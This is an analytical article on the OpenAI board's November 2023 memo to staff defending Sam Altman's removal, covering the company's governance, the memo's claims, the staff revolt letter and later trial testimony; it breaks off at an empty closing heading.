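# The OpenAI Board's November 2023 Memo to Staff on Sam Altman's Removal

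## What led the board to write to staff?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders. Over the weekend, investors, senior managers and Altman himself pressed them to reverse course. On the night of Sunday 19 November, the four directors who had voted him out sent employees a message, the Sunday memo, defending the decision. The outcome was still open, and the directors were trying to persuade the people whose support they most needed. Within a day most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and by 22 November Altman had his job back.

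### Who controlled OpenAI

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone. The founders and their backers pledged $1 billion and at first expected to spend very little of it. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million. The research also needed far more computing power than planned.

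In 2019 they therefore added a commercial company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A large purple box at the start of the paperwork emphasized this condition.

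The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed the commercial business through a management company it wholly owned, as the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The nonprofit's board therefore governed all of OpenAI. Microsoft had committed $13 billion and was by far the largest investor, but it had no seat on that board and no vote.

OpenAI's directors also had an unusual fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors of an ordinary business owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, who can vote them out if they perform badly. OpenAI's directors had to use their powers to further the mission, and the company told investors that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The directors could lawfully make a decision that cost the investors money, and the investors could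 not vote them out. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business said in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

This arrangement is relevant to the complaint the directors later made. Half of them worked elsewhere and knew the company mostly from what its executives told them. Yet the board was supposed to judge whether a fast-growing business was still serving its mission, and to decide when it had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's rights to the technology would stop. A board in that position can do very little if it can't rely on the chief executive's word. A loss of trust could therefore be serious for these directors even if nobody had stolen money or broken a law. The arrangement doesn't show whether they had good grounds for their distrust.

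### Six directors, four votes

At the start of November 2023 the board had six members, three of them OpenAI executives and three of them outsiders.

| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Dismissed, and removed from the board |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Not told beforehand; removed from the board |
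| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | In the majority |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | In the majority |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | In the majority |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute | In the majority |

The board had six members, a small number for a company with a reported value of $80 billion. Three other directors, the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. Their departures cut the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. As the BBC pointed out in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, four people could now make sweeping changes to the company.

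The three outside directors needed an executive's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. He had worked with Altman since OpenAI's founding, and he later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also given his fellow directors a confidential dossier on Altman's conduct.

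OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of directors add or remove a director, The Economist reported in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They could do so by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned. A simple majority could also dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI has since raised that threshold. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, examined the change as an expert witness for Musk in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that went to trial in 2026. On his reading, removing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors since October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

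### The dismissal

The four directors decided on Thursday 16 November, if *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of the trial evidence, has the date right. Brockman's account at the time fits that date, since he wrote that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had known of the dismissal in advance. Signatures were enough, so the four did not need a formal board meeting, which Brockman as chairman would normally have called.

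Altman learned of his removal at noon on Friday. According to Brockman, whose account O'Brien (2023) relayed in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, the directors asked Altman to join a video call with the whole board except Brockman. Sutskever told Altman that he was fired. Shortly afterward, Sutskever told Brockman in a separate call that he was off the board too.

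The public statement followed almost at once, on Friday. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman was leaving after "a deliberative review process by the board". The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They said the founders had "deliberately structured" OpenAI to advance its mission, thanked Altman for his contributions, and named Murati interim chief executive with their "utmost confidence". Brockman would give up the chairmanship but stay on as president.

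The directors gave no example of anything Altman had concealed or misstated, and OpenAI declined to answer when the Associated Press asked what the lack of candor had been about. Boards commonly use polite language when they part with a chief executive, but the directors' wording was severe and came close to publicly calling Altman a liar. His colleagues, his investors and the press spent the next two days guessing at the reason.

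Within hours, Brockman wrote to employees, "based on today's news, i quit", and posted the same message on X. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever defended the board's decision and rejected the suggestion that it had been a hostile takeover.

Microsoft had almost no warning. Fan and Nguyen and Confino both write that the company learned of Altman's removal a minute before the public did, but both took this from the news site Axios, so it amounts to one report. The Economist reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, got a call a few minutes before Altman himself was told, which would be somewhat earlier. In either version, the directors informed their largest backer without consulting it, as they were entitled to do. Microsoft's first public response was a mild statement that it remained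 committed to Murati and her team.

Microsoft's leaders didn't have much of an explanation two days later either. Early on Sunday morning Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and other senior colleagues offering "our best understanding of what was going on". He thought Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues". The email became public through the lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails (2026) reproduced its opening in *The fate of civilization is at stake*. Ordinary employees probably knew no more than Microsoft's executives, who were still piecing the story together.

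### The weekend talks

The directors had almost complete legal authority, but they needed other people's cooperation to run the company. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and much of Microsoft's investment came as cloud computing services instead of cash. Brenner remarked that investors had little formal say, but "they have a lot to say because they provide the capital". OpenAI depended even more on several hundred employees who could easily find work elsewhere.

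*Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a weekend report in Forbes that a group of investors planned to join with Microsoft, threaten lawsuits and have computing resources withheld until the board gave way. The sources were anonymous, and the report does not establish that Microsoft had agreed to the plan. Altman also had leverage over the board. According to the New York Times, he and Brockman had spent Friday night outlining a new AI company and discussing which former colleagues to bring, and they were already pitching it to investors.

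OpenAI's management also turned against the decision. Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, wanted Altman and Brockman back, as did Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Lightcap told staff in a memo on Saturday that the board had not acted over "malfeasance". Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that all three were pressing for both Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation. Altman was open to returning, but he wanted changes to the company's governance, including the removal of existing directors. By some accounts he also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing.

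That last condition, if he set it, would have been hard for the directors to meet. They had said publicly on Friday that he was not candid with them, and they could not have absolved him on Sunday without retracting their only stated reason for dismissing him.

Several news organisations reported that the board had agreed to resign, though their accounts differed. On Saturday The Verge reported that the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring Altman back, but had then "waffled" and missed a 5 p.m. Pacific time deadline. Many employees were reportedly ready to quit if the deadline passed, though Oreskovic could not tell whether any had. On Sunday afternoon Chang and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that the board had agreed in principle to step down but had so far refused to do so officially, and that the directors were vetting candidates to succeed them.

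All of this came from anonymous sources, and neither account includes a director confirming it. The people who talked to reporters that weekend may well have wanted the board gone, which would have given them reason to describe its departure as settled. Still, directors who are vetting their own successors have at least considered leaving. Most likely, they discussed resigning on conditions that nobody met, and the people negotiating with them took this for a promise.

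Employees, meanwhile, were hearing mostly from the executives. On Saturday night Kwon wrote to staff that the company was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return. By midday on Sunday both men were negotiating at the San Francisco headquarters, with Nadella leading the talks. Staff had good reason to think a deal was close.

The parties had reached an impasse over who should sit on the board and what its role should be. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, looked certain to get a seat on any new board. It was unclear whether Microsoft would get one, which directors would leave, and whether they would leave before or after choosing their replacements. These questions mattered to the four directors because once they resigned, they would have no further say over who oversaw the mission, and a board chosen by Altman would be poorly placed to supervise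 him.

During the talks, the directors also looked for someone else to run the company. They reportedly approached Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and both turned them down. They also asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, about a merger, but he declined to negotiate. By Sunday evening they had chosen Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

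Shear's appointment meant that Altman was not coming back, though a day earlier Kwon had led employees to expect that he would. Murati would lose the interim post after two days. The four directors had still not told staff anything in writing about their reasons beyond what they had published on Friday.

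## What did the memo say, and what did it leave out?

The four directors who had voted Altman out (D'Angelo, Toner, Sutskever and McCauley) all signed the Sunday memo. They defended the dismissal, praised Shear and conceded nothing to the investors and executives who wanted Altman back. Because the signatories had made the decision themselves, their signatures showed employees only that none of them had changed sides over the weekend. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that by Monday morning Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part and signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign.

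### How much of the text is public

Only excerpts of the memo, about a hundred words in total, are public. They come from *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out of CEO role* (2023) in The New York Times, whose reporters had viewed the document. Other outlets repeated the story. NDTV's *"His Behaviour...": OpenAI Stands By Decision To Fire Sam Altman, Says Report* (2023), for example, credited the Times, so it doesn't independently confirm the wording. A full copy could still emerge from *Musk v. Altman*. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) had not listed the memo among the exhibits by 1 May 2026, but more evidence became public after that date.

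The quotations have some support from the news site The Information, which reported that Sutskever had told staff much the same thing. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it, and its version said Altman's behavior had undermined the company's ability to supervise AI development. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* refers instead to the board's ability, which is closer to the Times' text and makes more sense. The Information may have been describing the memo itself or a separate message in similar words.

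Little of the memo's text is available, so the evidence that the directors cited no incident is the Times' report that the board "did not cite specific incidents". That report is fairly reliable, because the reporters had seen the memo and had every reason to mention an incident if it contained one.

### The directors' claims

The directors wrote that they stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". This is the boldest claim in the excerpts because it rules out every alternative to firing Altman. A board that distrusts its chief executive can warn him, demand written reports, hire its own staff to check what he tells it, or recruit more independent directors. To support the claim, the four directors would have had to show that they had tried such measures or had good reason to expect them to fail, but the published excerpts mention no alternatives.

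The weekend's talks are also hard to reconcile with the memo. If the directors discussed bringing Altman back, at least some of them seem to have thought for a time that another path was open. Altman texted Murati on Sunday night to ask why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. That is his description, and the directors may only have been exploring terms.

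The directors' central complaint was that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" as its mandate required. This is a claim about what Altman did and a claim about its effect. They need different evidence, because a chief executive can be evasive about small things without preventing anyone from supervising him. Evidence for the first would be occasions when he withheld or misstated something the directors needed to know, and evidence for the second would be decisions that they then made badly, late or not at all.

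The word "behavior" is broader and vaguer than "lack of transparency". It could include pressuring individual directors or playing them off against each other. Employees could not tell which conduct the directors meant.

The directors also wrote that Altman had "lost the trust of the board of directors". They were best placed to know this, and messages they exchanged before the dismissal could confirm it. But people can sincerely lose trust in someone for poor reasons, so the claim could be true and the decision still mistaken. The directors also called his removal "necessary to preserve the board's ability to execute its responsibilities". To support this claim, as with the "only path" claim, they needed some reason to think that nothing milder would have worked.

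The directors then stated a general rule, that it was "paramount that any CEO be honest and transparent" with the board. Hardly anyone at OpenAI would have disagreed with the rule, and it needs no evidence, but the implication that Altman had broken it mattered more. "Honest" is a stronger word than "transparent" here, because a person can fail to be transparent just by leaving things out, while a charge of dishonesty requires a false statement or an intention to mislead. In the published excerpts, the directors never write outright that Altman lied. To prove that he did, they would have to show that he told them something he knew was untrue.

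Finally, the directors told staff that Shear had a "unique mix of skills, expertise and relationships that will drive OpenAI forward". Employees could judge him by his record at Twitch, but he had barely begun to learn about OpenAI. Shear (2023) wrote on X at 1 a.m. on Monday that he had accepted the job after reflecting "for just a few hours" and had spent the day "drinking from the firehose". The directors had reportedly approached two other people before him, so "unique" is hard to take literally. They had also expressed their "utmost confidence" in Murati two days earlier, which gave staff some reason to discount this endorsement.

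Shear held the job for about 72 hours. When Altman returned, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result", as Fortune (2023) reported. His short tenure is weak evidence about his skills, because almost nobody could have run a company whose employees were threatening to leave together. It is better evidence about the "relationships", since he did not have enough support inside OpenAI to keep the company together without Altman.

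### Murati and the missing signature

Murati's endorsement would probably have influenced employees more than any outside director's, because she ran much of the company's technical work. Toner later testified that Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's. Sometime between 17 and 20 November, Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". *Mira Murati’s deposition*, which The Verge published in May 2026, describes her as "seeming to reference" the Sunday memo.

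That reading is an inference. It fits the timing, but Murati was not a director and would have had no obvious reason to sign a board statement unless someone asked her to. She could have meant another document, such as an announcement of Shear's appointment.

If Murati did mean the memo, she knew the directors' reasons when she refused. She told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not seem to understand that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself".

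Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process and "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*). The two women's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Murati could have heard the reasons in private and still objected that the directors would not give them to anybody else.

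### The other explanations staff received

By the early hours of Monday, employees could compare the memo with three other written statements about the dismissal.

| Statement | Author | Reason for the dismissal | Causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday announcement, 17 November | The board | Altman was "not consistently candid" with directors, which hindered their work | None |
| Lightcap memo, 18 November | Brad Lightcap, for management | A "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board | Malfeasance, and anything to do with financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices |
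| Sunday memo, 19 November | The four directors | Altman's behavior and lack of transparency undermined supervision | None in the published excerpts |
| Post on X, 20 November | Emmett Shear | Not stated | Any "specific disagreement on safety" |

In the Sunday memo, the directors repeated essentially the same charge they had made on Friday. They added the broader word "behavior", cited a loss of trust and insisted that they had no alternative. These additions made the accusation more emphatic, but the published parts of the memo contained almost no new facts.

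Lightcap's message was more informative in some respects, because he ruled out some reasons for the firing. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed it in full. Lightcap wrote that management had held "multiple conversations with the board" and could now "say definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the practices listed above. He also told employees that he shared their concerns about how the board had handled the process.

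The largest difference between the two memos is that the directors blamed Altman, while Lightcap wrote of a "breakdown in communication", which could be the fault of either side or of nobody. Managers who were working for Altman's return had an obvious reason to prefer the neutral phrase. Lightcap also wrote that the dismissal "took us all by surprise", although Murati had known beforehand. He may not have known that she had. His memo gave management's view of the board's reasons, and no director signed it.

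Still, the memos don't strictly contradict each other. The directors never alleged malfeasance in the excerpts, and a chief executive can mislead his board even if none of the business practices on Lightcap's list are at fault. But Lightcap's phrase "anything related to" is broad. If Altman had given directors wrong information about a safety procedure, the complaint would be about his candor but also related to safety. Employees could not tell whether anything like this had happened. The law firm that later investigated the dismissal largely agreed with Lightcap about what had not caused it, but its explanation, a loss of trust, was closer to the directors' account. Fortune (2024) quotes the firm's finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

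Shear addressed safety because the leading theory in the press was that a dispute over it had led to Altman's removal. Bloomberg had cited an unnamed source who described disagreements between Altman and the board over safety, commercialization and the speed of development. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before he took the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that its reasons were "completely different from that" and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

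The word "specific" narrows Shear's denial and leaves open the possibility that general worries about safety played a part. Some readers seized on the word at the time. Mason (2023), in *OpenAI's interim CEO pledges probe into Altman's exit, reform management*, left it out and reported that Altman's removal was not over any disagreement on the safety of powerful models, a broader denial than Shear had made.

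Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* cites a person familiar with the board's thinking, whose account fits the narrower reading. According to this person, the directors regarded the safe development of ever more capable technology as their main job, and felt they could not do it if they could not trust what Altman told them. On this account, trust mattered so much because of safety, even though no particular safety dispute led to the dismissal. Shear's statement is therefore compatible with the memo, but it isn't independent confirmation, because his information came from the people who had just hired him.

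In the same post, however, Shear wrote that "the process and communications around Sam's removal has been handled very badly". He promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report on the events leading up to that point, and said he would push for significant changes in governance if necessary. The directors had chosen Shear to run the company, and he made this promise within hours of their telling staff that they stood firmly by their decision.

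### Why the directors named no incident

The directors later said that there was no single incident to name. Axios' source gave a similar account that week, describing "a growing sense" that the majority could not rely on Altman to be fully candid. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, according to Robertson and colleagues, Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with "honesty and candor", not to any one action. A pattern is hard to convey in a short message because each example may look trivial on its own, and the writer has to explain why they belong together.

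Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (December 2023) gives a more concrete reason. During the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying to have another director removed. One person told Bloomberg that the board worried an apology for one incident might lead people to conclude that he had lost his job over that incident alone, whereas the directors thought the problems went deeper. The source was talking about the apology, not the memo, but the same worry would apply to an example in a memo.

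The directors may also have been protecting the people who had confided in them. According to Bloomberg, senior executives had brought them complaints about Altman, and employees approached them warily, fearing repercussions if he found out. A detailed example could have identified whoever supplied it, and Altman might well have been back in charge the next morning. Bloomberg doesn't report that the directors kept quiet for this reason.

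By December, the board was giving an ongoing independent investigation as another reason for its silence. That can't explain its silence in the memo, because the investigation did not exist when the memo went out on Sunday, 19 November. Shear announced his own plan for one only afterwards.

The directors also gave Altman and investors little explanation. Altman testified that on the Friday the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. The Times reported that investors received no further information over the weekend. The directors went through their case with Murati, so they could evidently explain it when they wanted to.

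Employees could not judge the charge without facts. The directors were asking several hundred people to accept, on their word, that a chief executive many of them knew and liked had been dishonest with his board. Most staff had not seen his dealings with the directors, so their own experience of him could not settle the matter. Apart from two examples that Sutskever gave aloud, they had only general statements. Toner did not make her first extensive public remarks until May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The directors also hurt their case by demanding transparency from Altman while offering very little themselves.

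The board seems to have misjudged how much it needed to explain. Axios' source said the directors had expected an outside campaign against the decision but not near-unanimous opposition from employees. A brief memo would have seemed less risky if they thought most staff would accept the decision or wait for more information.

The directors' reasons for caution are stronger for complaints that came from employees than for what Altman had said to the directors themselves. They could have described the incident for which he had offered to apologize and said it was one example among several. Directors had witnessed it, so describing it would not have betrayed any employee's confidence. Altman might have disputed the details, and an OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that its account of those conversations "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". But employees could then have asked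 both sides about a specific event.

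## How did employees respond?

Few employees attended the Sunday night meeting where OpenAI introduced Shear to staff. Business Insider reported that Sutskever gave two examples of Altman's lack of candor at the meeting: Altman had assigned the same project to two people, and he had told two directors different things about the same employee.

Staff found the examples unconvincing. Managers often give two people overlapping work, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to see who does it better, and this isn't dishonest unless they hide it. The story about the employee better supports the directors' charge, since a chief executive who tells two directors different things may be playing them off against each other. But Altman may also have changed his mind between the two conversations, and the reported example includes no decision that went wrong as a result. Both incidents seemed minor compared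 with the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive. Few people attended the meeting, so most staff can only have heard the examples second-hand.

### The staff letter

By Monday morning, employees were circulating a letter to the board. The technology journalist Kara Swisher was the first to post it online, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*. The full text is in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

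The signatories mainly accused the board of incompetence. They wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work", and that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They did not write that Altman had been candid, so an employee could have agreed with their criticism of the board's process and judgment while still suspecting that he had misled the directors.

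They also complained that managers had asked many times for specific facts and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". The directors had evidently told managers something, since the signatories wrote that managers had "carefully listened to your concerns", and Murati had heard the directors' reasons in detail. Sutskever had given the other directors a written dossier making a case against Altman, and by some accounts Murati had supplied much of the material. Both signed the letter, and most of their colleagues had no way of knowing that the two had helped to assemble evidence.

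The signatories also objected that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". They left out the likely reason, which was that Murati had been working to reverse the dismissal. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that when Altman asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, she said yes. The directors could hardly keep an interim chief executive who was rehiring the man they had just fired, but a second change of leader in one weekend did nothing to reassure staff.

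Employees also wrote that the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This allegation probably alarmed them more. The directors could defend the remark in principle, because they ran a charity that owed its duty to a mission, and the company was only a means of pursuing it. But employees heard it from managers who wanted the board gone, and it concerned their jobs and shares.

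The signatories wanted every current director to resign, two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" under the two men. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". This made the threat sound firmer than it was, because "may choose" left each person free to stay, which also made signing easier.

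Signatures came in fast on Monday 20 November. Shacknews' *OpenAI employees call for board's resignation after Sam Altman ousting* reported 505 in the morning. AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023), relaying NBC News, put the number at about 667 the same day. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95 percent of employees had signed by mid-afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter cited in a Financial Times report that ran as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

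The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press had obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature belonged to an employee. Discounting a few dozen doubtful names would have made little difference to the letter's overall level of support.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft made a mass resignation much easier. Employees would usually each have to find a new job and trust that colleagues would leave too, but on Sunday Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who chose to follow them to a new AI research subsidiary, The Irish Times reported. Staff could keep the same colleagues and leaders, and Microsoft already supplied the computing power for their research.

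Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join his start-up, Inflection. Hetzner (2023) concluded in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that the threat of a brain drain had ended the dispute and that Nadella had "shrewdly forced the board's hand" with his job guarantee.

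Employees' threat to quit was credible, but nobody found out how many would have left. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test employees' willingness to quit.

Altman and his allies seem to have regarded Microsoft as second best. During Sunday's talks he texted Murati that they needed to "start preparing for plan b", which probably meant the move to Microsoft. After his return, in one of the messages to staff that he and Taylor published, he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". Lopatto and Field reported that he testified at the trial that working purely on research at Microsoft had tempted him, but that he "cared about the mission and the people". The employees' threat was useful mainly for getting OpenAI back under Altman, and for that the directors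 only had to believe it.

### Did the letter answer the memo?

The letter seems to have been a reply to the directors' memo, since the directors sent the memo on Sunday night and the letter was public on Monday morning. Business Insider supports this reading, reporting that the letter was drafted a few hours after the meeting with Shear.

Employees may have had a letter to the board, or at least a plan for one, before the memo went out. In one of the 78 messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over about 14 hours, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Altman would have had most reason to ask this while he could still hope to change the directors' minds, which suggests that he asked before the memo.

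*Mira Murati's deposition* dates one text, in which Altman asked whether the signs were good or bad, to around 2:30 a.m. on Monday, without a time zone. This cannot be San Francisco time, because Altman asked a few messages later who the new chief executive would be, and Shear had publicly accepted the job by 1 a.m. there. If the time is in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November, Altman sent the text at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday. That fits the conversation, because Murati told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place "tonight".

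Other exhibits don't settle the matter. An index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, dates Toner's Slack message announcing Shear to 1:42 a.m. UTC but also describes it as late Sunday night in San Francisco. These can't both be right, because 1:42 a.m. UTC was 5:42 p.m. there. The text about the letter has no published time, so its place in the sequence has to be inferred from what Altman and Murati were discussing.

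Most likely, someone began the letter on Sunday evening or earlier and employees finished it overnight. The final version dates from Sunday night at the earliest, because the signatories complained about Murati's replacement and referred to Microsoft's new subsidiary. They did not quote the memo or respond to its claims, but their complaint about evidence applied to the memo, since the directors had cited no incident. The memo probably didn't cause the revolt, but it gave undecided employees little reason not to join.

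### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever signed the memo on Sunday night and the staff letter by early Monday morning in San Francisco. He wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. By signing the letter, he had in effect called for his own resignation, although he did not say he would leave the board. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had increasingly pressured him over the weekend to change sides.

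Sutskever apologized for his part in the removal and for the damage to the company, but he did not withdraw the accusation that Altman had lacked candor. His reversal is therefore weak evidence that the accusation was false. He could have believed it throughout and still regretted the harm caused by acting on it.

Sutskever's change of mind could not reverse the decision by itself, because the other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board. But it badly weakened their political position, since he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and he had abandoned the decision within hours of defending it to staff. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had "signed our petition". The other three directors had still not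 resigned by the end of the day.

### Murati's silence

Murati was the first to sign the letter. She also posted on X that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that many employees repeated. On Sunday, she privately told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

Toner had expected Murati to act differently. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Toner said Murati was watching to see which way the wind blew and had not realized that "she was the wind". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also highlighted this testimony.

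Murati has defended herself by pointing to the danger OpenAI was in. In her deposition, she said the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson and colleagues. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, she said she felt she had to act quickly once she realized what the decision could do to the company, and that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report.

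Her messages from the time support that explanation, although it could be hindsight. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support that would bring the team together, explaining that it was "very important" that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who ran rival AI laboratories. She was also rehiring Altman and signing petitions, so "passive" describes only how she treated the directors' case.

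But Murati's explanation doesn't fully answer Toner. Murati could have argued for Altman's return and still told colleagues that she had raised concerns about him. Perhaps she feared this would deepen the split. Because she didn't tell them, employees judged the directors' charge without knowing that the first person on their list had contributed to it. Some might have taken it more seriously if they had known.

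### Why so many people signed

The 747 signatories, nearly all of OpenAI's employees, had different reasons for signing. Many were loyal to Altman. Hundreds of employees had posted messages or heart symbols on X in support of his return, and the researcher Noam Brown wrote there that "everyone" at OpenAI was united and that this was "not a civil war". Others were angry about the process, the complaint the signatories explained at greatest length. Someone with no strong feelings about Altman could object to two changes of chief executive in three days with hardly any explanation.

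Many also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that would have let employees sell some of their shares to outside investors at a company valuation of $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have left the shares worth very little. Employees who wanted the sale to go ahead therefore had reason to threaten to leave but also to hope they wouldn't have to, which fits the way Altman's side treated Microsoft as a fallback. This doesn't prove that money was the deciding factor, because an employee who stood to lose a fortune could also sincerely think the board had behaved badly.

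Work visas were a further concern. Employees whose right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs had much more to fear from OpenAI's collapse than citizens did. Microsoft's promise of a job gave them some protection.

Some employees may have signed the letter because they felt they had to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than humans, refused to sign. He later explained why on a podcast, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign, but he objected to details of the letter, in particular that the signatories did not call for the new board to be independent. He also said that there was pressure to sign.

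His objection is a little puzzling, since the signatories asked for two "lead independent directors". Perhaps he wanted the whole board to be independent, or doubted that anyone nominated by Altman's supporters would be independent.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 and gave leaking information as its main reason. He said the people who questioned him beforehand asked about his loyalty to the company and his conduct during the board crisis. He also said they told him he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of a security memo he had shared with the board. His dismissal is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI punished people for not signing. thezvi argued that if employees expected retaliation, many would have signed to protect themselves, and the 95 percent figure would be meaningless.

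Pressure to sign a letter grows as more people sign, and by Monday afternoon anyone who hadn't signed the employees' letter was in a very small minority. That pressure may have strongly influenced the last hundred or so signers. The first 500 signatures are harder to explain this way, because those people signed before they could know that almost everyone would. The letter is good evidence that most employees wanted Altman back and the directors gone, and weaker evidence that 97 percent would have gone to Microsoft. It has almost no bearing on whether Altman had been candid with the board.

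### The deal

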